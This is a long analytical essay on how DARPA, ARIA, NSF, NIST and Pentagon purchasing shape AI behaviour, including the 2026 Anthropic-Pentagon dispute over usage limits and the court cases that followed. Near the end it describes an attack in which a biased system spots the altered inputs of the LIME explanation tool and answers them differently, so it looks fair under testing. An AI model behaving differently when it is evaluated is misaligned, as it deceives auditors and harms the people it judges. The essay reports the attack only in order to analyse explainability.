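In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue that the DARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on a young technology that could improve quickly, in a field where good ideas aren't getting developed for lack of money or coordination. Research on safe AI behavior fit that description well around 2017. It fits less well now in areas where AI companies do the same work, because a three-year program can be out of date before it ends.

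The best data on project selection come from ARPA-E, the US energy agency built on the DARPA model. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to compare the projects that program directors chose with those it would have funded by following reviewers' average scores. The directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

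Suppose one proposal scores 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and another scores 5, 5 and 1. The averages are 4.0 and about 3.7, so a strict ranking favors the first. The second would have a better chance if an ARPA-E director made the choice. This helps unpopular safety topics, because one convinced reviewer and one convinced director may be enough to get a proposal funded.

In another paper, *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's records to examine what happened after projects were selected. Staff reviewed projects every quarter and often changed their milestones, budgets and schedules, which would rarely happen with an NSF grant.

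This doesn't prove that the directors chose well, because nobody can observe the results of the projects they rejected. The NIH fellowship study by Ginther and Heggeness found that staff who overrode review scores picked weaker candidates than they would have by following the scores. But those staff were looking for promising people, while ARPA-E's directors were looking for unusual ideas, most of which fail even under a good director.

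### Congress asks for a military purpose

Congress can narrow a manager's choices. *Computing, research, and war* describes American AI research as "mainly a story about military support", and in the 1960s that support came with few conditions. The Mansfield Amendment, passed in 1969 during the Vietnam War, restricted military research money to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress relaxed the wording the next year to allow a potential relationship, but managers still had to explain how the military might use research such as automated theorem proving.

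AI research shifted toward applications and shorter deadlines. The amendment's influence is hard to separate from the preferences of DARPA's leaders, since Heilmeier, who arrived in 1975, also wanted practical results from the AI laboratories. Meeting a program's target didn't guarantee more money. DARPA's speech understanding program of 1971 to 1976 aimed for a system that could handle about 1,000 words with few errors. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met that target, but DARPA declined to fund a follow-on program.

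In 1983, DARPA began Strategic Computing, a program on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop general technologies such as chips, computer vision and speech recognition. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on military applications he could show to Congress. The plan therefore promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

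The planners worked backward from these machines. They estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system (a program built from hand-written rules) that had about 6,500 rules and could apply 7,000 per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The gap made faster expert systems a research goal, although nobody knew whether such rules could steer a vehicle.

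The vehicle followed a road by itself in 1985, but shadows confused it, and preparing for public demonstrations took its builders' time away from the underlying problems. DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. The program still benefited AI research. Its vision funding also supported Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vans, on which a neural network learned to steer in the late 1980s, and Charles Wayne's scored speech contests began in the same years. Most of the applications that had justified the spending disappointed, but some of the general research proved very useful, roughly as Kahn would have predicted.

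### ASIMOV: scoring the ethics of autonomous weapons

DARPA's ASIMOV is one of two recent programs that try to measure acceptable behavior directly. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose stories are about robots that follow ethical laws with bad results. In its public call, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for a way to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would handle it. The program doesn't pay anyone to build a weapon.

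The reference values come from the Pentagon's five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each team breaks these down into things a computer can check in a simulated attack, such as whether the weapon respected a list of forbidden targets, estimated civilian damage or could break off the attack. The weapon then gets a readiness level for each principle, so it might reach level 8 on "equitable" but only level 5 on "responsible".

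DARPA then scores the benchmark itself, using three measures:

| Measure | What it means | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that give the right level when details change slightly | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far a team can cut the number of inputs and keep the benchmark effective | None | Not set in the call |

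In DARPA's example of repeatability, a team runs 50 similar situations and gets the same scores in 30 of them. This 60% repeatability is below the first target. But a benchmark that rated every weapon at level 5 would score 100%, even where that level was wrong. The formal definition avoids this problem by requiring the *correct* level, but then somebody has to know the correct level for each situation, and ethicists and officers may disagree.

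An independent group on ethics, law and society advises the teams and reviews the scenarios. The government's test team decides whether a benchmark covers enough, and the call gives the ethics group no veto. The call's examples of things to observe include the ability to disengage and to choose another target, but not the ability to ask an operator. A team could add this, but wouldn't have to.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts (DARPA, 2024). The recipients included Lockheed Martin and part of RTX, two of the largest American arms makers, and the University of New South Wales. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) describes the university's partners at Arizona State University. Kitware, a software company, received $3.9 million (Kitware, 2024). Arms makers know how targeting systems work, but they also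 have an interest in a benchmark that their future products can pass.

The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". He also hoped the program would lead a national conversation about the ethics of autonomous weapons. That is a good reason to fund it even if its measurements never fully work, because a debate about which situations a benchmark should include is more specific than one about whether weapons should be "ethical".

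On its planned schedule of two 12-month phases, ASIMOV should be finishing about now. DARPA promised that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published any scores or said whether it cut any teams after the first year. In describing the program's aims, DARPA's *ASIMOV* calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet". This makes sense for most weapon failures, such as hitting the wrong building, but the commander's intent can itself be unethical. A benchmark that rewards adherence to that intent therefore needs a separate standard for judging it, such as the laws of war.

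### In the Moment: matching people whom others trust

The In the Moment program deals with decisions that have no agreed answer, such as which of two wounded soldiers to treat first when both might die. DARPA (2022) planned it to run for three and a half years in two phases. Its hypothesis is that people will be more willing to hand over a hard decision to a system that decides the way they would.

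The teams first give medical personnel a series of dilemmas and use the answers to measure their "attributes". They then give the same dilemmas to an AI system and "map its responses into the reference distribution" of the trusted people, according to the plan quoted by Defence Connect. Suppose a medic puts a patient from her own unit first in eight out of ten dilemmas. A system that does so seven times gets a higher alignment score than one that does so three times, because its choices are closer to hers.

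In the Moment takes its reference values from individuals, while ASIMOV takes them from official principles. Researchers still choose which attributes to measure. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report on four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*: how much someone considers patients' responsibility for what happened, favors their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current patient.

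The study recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and reports results for 64. Each participant saw decisions by systems that matched them well or badly, and rated how much they trusted each system.

Better-matched systems earned more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The result for delegation looks stronger. Participants chose a system aligned with a person over an unaligned baseline 85% of the time, but they had to pick one of the two, so this doesn't show that medics would rather delegate than decide for themselves. Employees of Kitware, which built some of the aligned systems, co-wrote the paper.

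The alignment score measures how closely a system's decisions resemble a person's, so a high score doesn't make a decision acceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who gets treated first. A system that faithfully copied a medic who favored her own unit could earn her trust and still break that rule. DARPA assigned part of the program to legal and ethical questions, which the score doesn't cover.

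DARPA (2023) expected the second phase to cover mass casualties, but according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it extends the work to cybersecurity instead. In its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told small businesses that there was still no standard set of attributes and invited them to look for ones that predict trust. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports 60 related publications and says the company's decision-making software is open source, so other researchers can at least check that part. DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from the cybersecurity phase.

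### Does defense money bend research or rescue it?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, read defense funding calls as a way of enlisting academics. They started with 46,175 federal calls, kept those from the Pentagon, and ended up with 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used search tools and a statistical model of topics to find calls worth reading closely. (Suchman had also coauthored a critique of Strategic Computing in 1984.)

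They criticize the label "basic research", which lets a professor think of her work as unconnected to war. For example, a 2024 fellowship call invites "blue sky" research but requires a link to long-term national security needs. They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a funder praises a technology, names a flaw that keeps it from working in battle, and offers money to fix it. They found that one program's neuroscience topic had moved from helping people recover from brain injuries toward connecting soldiers with AI systems.

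Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative rather than a survey of the whole collection. Funding calls also show what the Pentagon hoped to fund, but not what researchers did with the money or what they would have studied without it. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) builds on the analysis and urges researchers to refuse military funding where they can.

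Defenders of this funding reply that it paid for reliability work nobody else would support. The Pentagon has a practical reason to care, since an enemy will try to put its machines in situations their makers never expected. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the critics' own collection, where calls from 2017 and 2018 cited deep learning's "crippling fragility" and several barred deep learning altogether, while companies were rushing to adopt it. Shephard Media's *Assured Autonomy programme launched* describes a DARPA program on checking that autonomous systems operate safely. The US Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters* (2024) lists secure and resilient systems among DARPA's four areas of AI research.

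DARPA program managers sometimes build on work that others have already funded. DARPA's HACMS program used mathematical proofs to protect software from hackers, and one of its main components was seL4, the core of an operating system. An Australian research center had proved seL4 correct in 2009, before HACMS began. DARPA's contribution was to put such software into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and pay experts to attack it, which few civilian funders would have done.

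The two sides are partly answering different questions. Defense money can make systems more reliable, including weapons, and someone who objects to a weapon has no reason to be reassured by better engineering.

### Safeguarded AI, a civilian version

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors much the same freedom without a military mission. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around a "gatekeeper". Before an AI system could act in a critical setting such as a power grid, it would have to supply a mathematical proof that the action was safe enough. One form of the requirement limits the added chance of harm:

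$$P(\text{harm if it acts}) - P(\text{harm if it does nothing}) \le \varepsilon$$

Someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the programme funds research on how the people affected could take part in that choice. The proof also holds only for a mathematical model of the grid, so a proven action could still be dangerous if the model contains an error.

The original plan included money to train specialized AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling two colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would more likely than not select nobody, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, into tools for writing and checking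 proofs.

This was a quick response to good evidence, and a committee might have spent the money anyway. It was also hard on the applicants, who had presumably spent weeks on proposals that nobody would review.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that in 2026 the agency also canceled a planned call on physical systems and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

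Through these changes, the programme kept its priority on checkable proofs but dropped the goal that powerful AI should act *only* through a gatekeeper. Outsiders can see the difference because ARIA has kept both plans public and given its reasons. DARPA has so far disclosed less about the change of subject in its In the Moment program.

### When the manager leaves

A manager's departure doesn't automatically end a program, because the contracts are with the agency. Matt Turek, who launched In the Moment, had become deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office by 2024, and the program continued. Ammann's promotion at ARIA was an easy transition because she already knew the teams and shared most of Dalrymple's aims.

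A DARPA manager can start work on a neglected problem without having to persuade a panel, but the risk is that a successor can stop it just as freely. In the Strategic Computing program, Kahn left in 1985, and Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office two years later, cut funding for AI because he doubted it was ready for large investments.

A priority is probably most at risk at the end of a program, when the contracts run out and nobody has a duty to propose another program. It is more likely to survive if a military service has started paying for it, or if the teams have released tools that other people use. ASIMOV's benchmarks could outlast their program manager this way, but only if weapons testers adopt them.

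Program managers sometimes take a priority with them to another funder. Kathleen Fisher started HACMS at DARPA, and John Launchbury and Raymond Richards managed it after she left. She is now ARIA's chief executive, and Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the ARIA programme's new focus on cybersecurity can work.

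## What the Pentagon requires of the AI models it buys

DARPA pays for research on how machines should behave in war, but the Pentagon also buys models that companies have already trained. For those models, the contract sets which uses are acceptable. A developer such as Anthropic sells its model with a usage policy that lists what the customer promises not to do. Most businesses accept the policy as written. The Pentagon is a large enough customer to bring its own terms, and if these conflict with the developer's, one side has to give way or there is no sale. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give way on two points, and the Pentagon tried to cut it off from the entire defense industry.

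### Training, usage policy and law

Three limits that work very differently might keep an officer from using a model for a task: the developer trained the model to refuse, the usage policy forbids the task, or the task is illegal.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores.

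The usage policy is only a promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on Pentagon systems and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or a partner company.

The law applies whatever the contract says, but it has gaps. Suppose an analyst asks a model to turn purchased phone location records into a list of everyone who attended a protest. The model might do it, because each step looks like ordinary data work. Anthropic's policy banned mass surveillance of Americans, though it's debatable whether one protest counts as "mass". It's also unclear whether the request is legal. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed one for data it had bought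 from brokers.

Training can also block something that the contract and the law both allow. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nobody accused the agency of misusing the model.

An "any lawful use" clause removes the limits in the company's usage policy but leaves the other two kinds of limits in place. A company that signs one can't object when the Pentagon uses its model for a legal purpose the company dislikes. The model may still refuse, because signing a new contract doesn't change how the model was trained.

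### The Pentagon's rules for itself

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. These are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

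Under the directive's version of "stop and ask", a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get more input from an operator. This behavioral requirement applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarizes intelligence for a targeting team, even if the team relies heavily on the summaries.

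In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted the five ethical principles that ASIMOV's teams are trying to measure. The principles cover all of the Pentagon's AI, including office software. Staff should use judgment and care (responsible), reduce unintended bias (equitable), understand the technology and be able to audit it (traceable), test it for defined uses (reliable), and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (governable). The principles set no passing scores or penalties. Since 2023, the directive has required AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

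On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) later cited that sentence.

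As of early December 2026, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of these documents. The directive and the principles bind its own staff, and its leaders can change them without asking Congress. The strategy binds contracting officials and, through them, companies that sign the new terms. A company that accepts "any lawful use" because it trusts Directive 3000.09 is therefore relying on a rule the Pentagon can rewrite.

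### How the negotiations with Anthropic failed

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, apparently without complaints about its performance. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which in practice meant fully autonomous weapons.

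In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

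Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Michael's four-page memo on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

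### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

Section 3252 of the military code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks through malware on a USB drive, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 of the procurement code, from 2018, is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Companies challenge a section 4713 decision directly in a federal appeals court, in this case the D.C. Circuit.

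On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation, the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She expressly left the Pentagon free to move to another AI provider by lawful means.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 decision while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military gets AI during a war, and thought the military's interest was stronger. They didn't decide who was right, but they found that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, so they expedited the case.

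On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It offered no evidence of such a plan and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

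That left distrust, which Michael's memo partly attributed to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. (She rejected a further claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.)

A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on section 4713, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen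 Henderson, who later dissented, saw "a spectacular overreach by the government".

The broader wording of section 4713 may explain part of the difference. The judges also seem to disagree about what the government must prove when nobody can fully inspect a model. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic might actually interfere. Katsas thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

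| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, March 26 | Refusal to suspend the decision, April 8 |
| Final ruling | Designation set aside, August 27 | Exclusion upheld, September 25 |
| Still open | Appeal in the Ninth Circuit | Request for rehearing by the full court |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

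For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Contractors may use Claude for other customers, and Lin's judgment prevents the government from enforcing the wider boycott.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. Company limits also create practical problems. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on that call during a missile attack. If several vendors each set their own limits, officers would also have to remember which uses were forbidden for each model.

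Vague terms add to the difficulty, because a company and its customer could sincerely disagree about them during an operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, but an officer who had heard about the question might still have wondered whether the company would object next time.

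Anthropic argues that a developer knows best how its product fails. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Similarly, an engine maker can refuse to approve an engine for conditions in which it doubts the engine's reliability, and the air force can then buy a different one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor, which weakens Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

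Concern about reliability is a stronger reason to limit Claude's use in weapons than in surveillance. A later version of Claude might be good enough to control a weapon, and the Pentagon could test that. More capable models would only make mass surveillance easier. Amodei gave a technical reason for the surveillance limit, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, which is a political judgment. A company may refuse to sell its product on that basis, but its expertise in AI does not give it special authority on surveillance law. Congress could set the limits itself with a law that applied to every vendor.

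The Pentagon's argument justifies, at most, buying from another company, not telling a defense contractor that it can't use Claude to write advertisements.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In its published account, OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. It also listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Within days it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

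The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every target, so the clause doesn't rule out all autonomous attacks. OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and autonomous weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon's use must still meet them even if the rules later change.

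OpenAI relies more on technology. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. As described, this arrangement gives OpenAI more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, although the Pentagon's stated fear was that a vendor would interfere with a model in use. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the full contract and the system in operation.

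Other developers have said less about their terms. If officials have followed the January strategy, any company with a new contract has accepted "any lawful use" in some form. Some employees disagreed with their companies' approach, and OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Purchasing compared with research and standards

Purchasing is by far the fastest of these instruments. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk seven weeks after his strategy came out, while a European standard takes years. Some of the speed came from skipping steps. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but Lin found no record of what alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

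The two limits had been part of Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon for about two years. They now count as lost from the Pentagon's standard terms under the definition used earlier, although OpenAI's agreement keeps parts of them.

The effects spread beyond the military. The State Department, the Treasury and other civilian agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Even after Lin's judgment, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A standards committee or a DARPA program manager has no comparable way to frighten a company's other customers.

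This gave the Pentagon a lot of influence over Anthropic's business, but it's much less clear that it changed how any model behaves. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Anthropic retrained the commercial version of Claude because of the dispute. An "any lawful use" clause controls what the customer may do, so it doesn't affect whether an agent asks before deleting a folder.

The Pentagon's model tests are a better tool for that. Before approving a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. The Pentagon could reject a model that guesses when it should ask. If it did so consistently, developers who wanted its business would have a reason to train their models to ask, and civilian users might benefit too. But the test results don't appear to be public, so other buyers can't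 use them.

Purchasing is also the hardest of the three to contest. Anyone can comment on a European draft standard, but a vendor and the Pentagon negotiate in private, and the Americans whose data a model might search are not involved. Outsiders know the details mostly because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued. It could afford two lawsuits, and more than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting it. After nine months it has won one case and lost the other. Neither court considered whether "any lawful use" is a sensible contract term, and the Pentagon remained free to insist on it.

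CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The concern is reasonable, though both have an interest in raising it. A smaller developer that has followed the case might accept the Pentagon's terms without voicing its doubts, leaving no court record of them.

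## Explainable AI followed from a defense program to European law

In the Anthropic litigation, a judge called Claude "a fundamental black box". In May 2017, DARPA launched its Explainable AI program (XAI), which paid researchers to make such systems easier to understand. Explainability later appeared as a priority in NSF funding calls, NIST guidance and the EU's AI Act, so we can compare what each institution meant by an explanation and whether it checked that explanations helped anyone.

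### The analyst who needs a reason

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the program's call for proposals, presents the problem of explainability as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI programs followed rules that people had written and could print out the steps of their reasoning, but they were expensive to build and broke down easily. Systems that learned from data worked much better, but they stored what they learned in a form that people couldn't read.

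The program manager, David Gunning, wanted to help people who depend on an AI system's output. One of his examples was an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to investigate something the system has flagged. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 paper by Gunning and Aha, defined an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. This definition is demanding because a plausible reason for one decision may not help the analyst predict the system's next one.

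DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

In its call, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It expected the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, to be the hardest to explain, and simple ones, such as decision trees, to be less accurate, though its graph of this trade-off was only "notional". DARPA therefore funded several approaches, including deep networks that learn features people can name, models that are easier to read from the start, and tools that test a finished model on many inputs and build a simpler imitation of it. BBN, which had won DARPA's 1987 speech contest, worked on a system to answer questions about pictures and give reasons such as "this object is a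 bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

The trade-off was less strict than the graph suggested. Turek reported in the July 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that one team had used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence. This check raised the classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a simple model can often match a deep network, but these gains don't show that.

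### How DARPA measured understanding and trust

DARPA required experiments with people. Gunning and Aha list five things to measure: whether an explanation meets criteria for a good one, and whether users are satisfied with it, can predict the system's behavior in new situations, do their task better, and know when to trust the system.

Some participants used the AI system with explanations and others used it without them. Teams could also test partial explanations and a conventional system. The comparison between the first two groups matters most, because without it a team might credit its explanations with an improvement that came from the AI's advice.

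It also makes sense to measure trust separately from task performance. Suppose the analyst makes yes-or-no decisions with a system whose accuracy is $a$. She accepts a share $r_c$ of its correct advice and a share $r_w$ of its wrong advice. Her own accuracy is then

$$a\,r_c + (1-a)(1-r_w).$$

Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a user accepts 70% of its advice, whether or not it is correct. She gets 62 decisions right, 56 by accepting correct advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. If explanations only make her more trusting, so that she accepts 85%, she gets 71 right (68 + 3) but catches only three of the system's 20 mistakes instead of six. If the system were right only half the time, the extra trust wouldn't improve her accuracy.

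The program's user studies had involved 12,700 people by 2021, about 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could worsen performance. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Turek's slides give no effect sizes, so these findings are hard to weigh.

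People can be better at understanding a system than at doing the task it performs. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar examples. The radiologists were then better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. Being able to predict the algorithm's answers could help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but it doesn't mean patients would get better diagnoses.

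In their 2021 retrospective on the program, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues concluded that no universal solution exists, because different users need different kinds of explanation. A doctor, for example, would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

DARPA also made it somewhat harder to compare teams. In its 2016 call, it promised that all teams would eventually face common test problems defined by the government's evaluator. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator chose the problems. Nobody can rank explanations the way NIST ranked speech systems if teams test them on different tasks.

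The second half of Turek's presentation was about evaluating decisions that have no right answer. It outlined the idea behind In the Moment, which is that a medic might trust a system because it decides as she would, even if she doesn't hear its reasons.

### NSF's broader interest

NSF funded explainability research with fewer conditions. In 2019, NSF and Amazon started a program on fairness in AI, with Amazon paying half the cost. The program listed explainability as one of several possible topics, and researchers could choose whom to explain a model to and how to judge the explanation.

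In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, NSF invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. These methods produce explanations mainly for engineers. The explanations are useful for safety, since an engineer might discover that a model is misleading its users, who couldn't tell from its answers. But a project could win a grant without testing its explanations on users.

### NIST's four principles

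NIST published a draft on explainable AI in August 2020, which NIST intended "to stimulate a conversation". The people who sent comments included employees of Workday, which sells software for hiring, and of Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons center, according to NIST. The final version came out in September 2021. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

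| NIST principle | Meaning | Closest DARPA measure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | None; DARPA took this for granted |
| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | User satisfaction and ability to predict the system |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output | No separate measure |
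| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Users' ability to judge when to trust the system |

Explanation accuracy is an important addition because a satisfying explanation can be false. The popular tool LIME explains a decision by making many small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a biased system detects these altered inputs and answers them differently. A lender's software could discriminate against real applicants but look fair whenever it was tested with LIME. If users were satisfied with the false explanation, a developer who measured only satisfaction would count it as a success.

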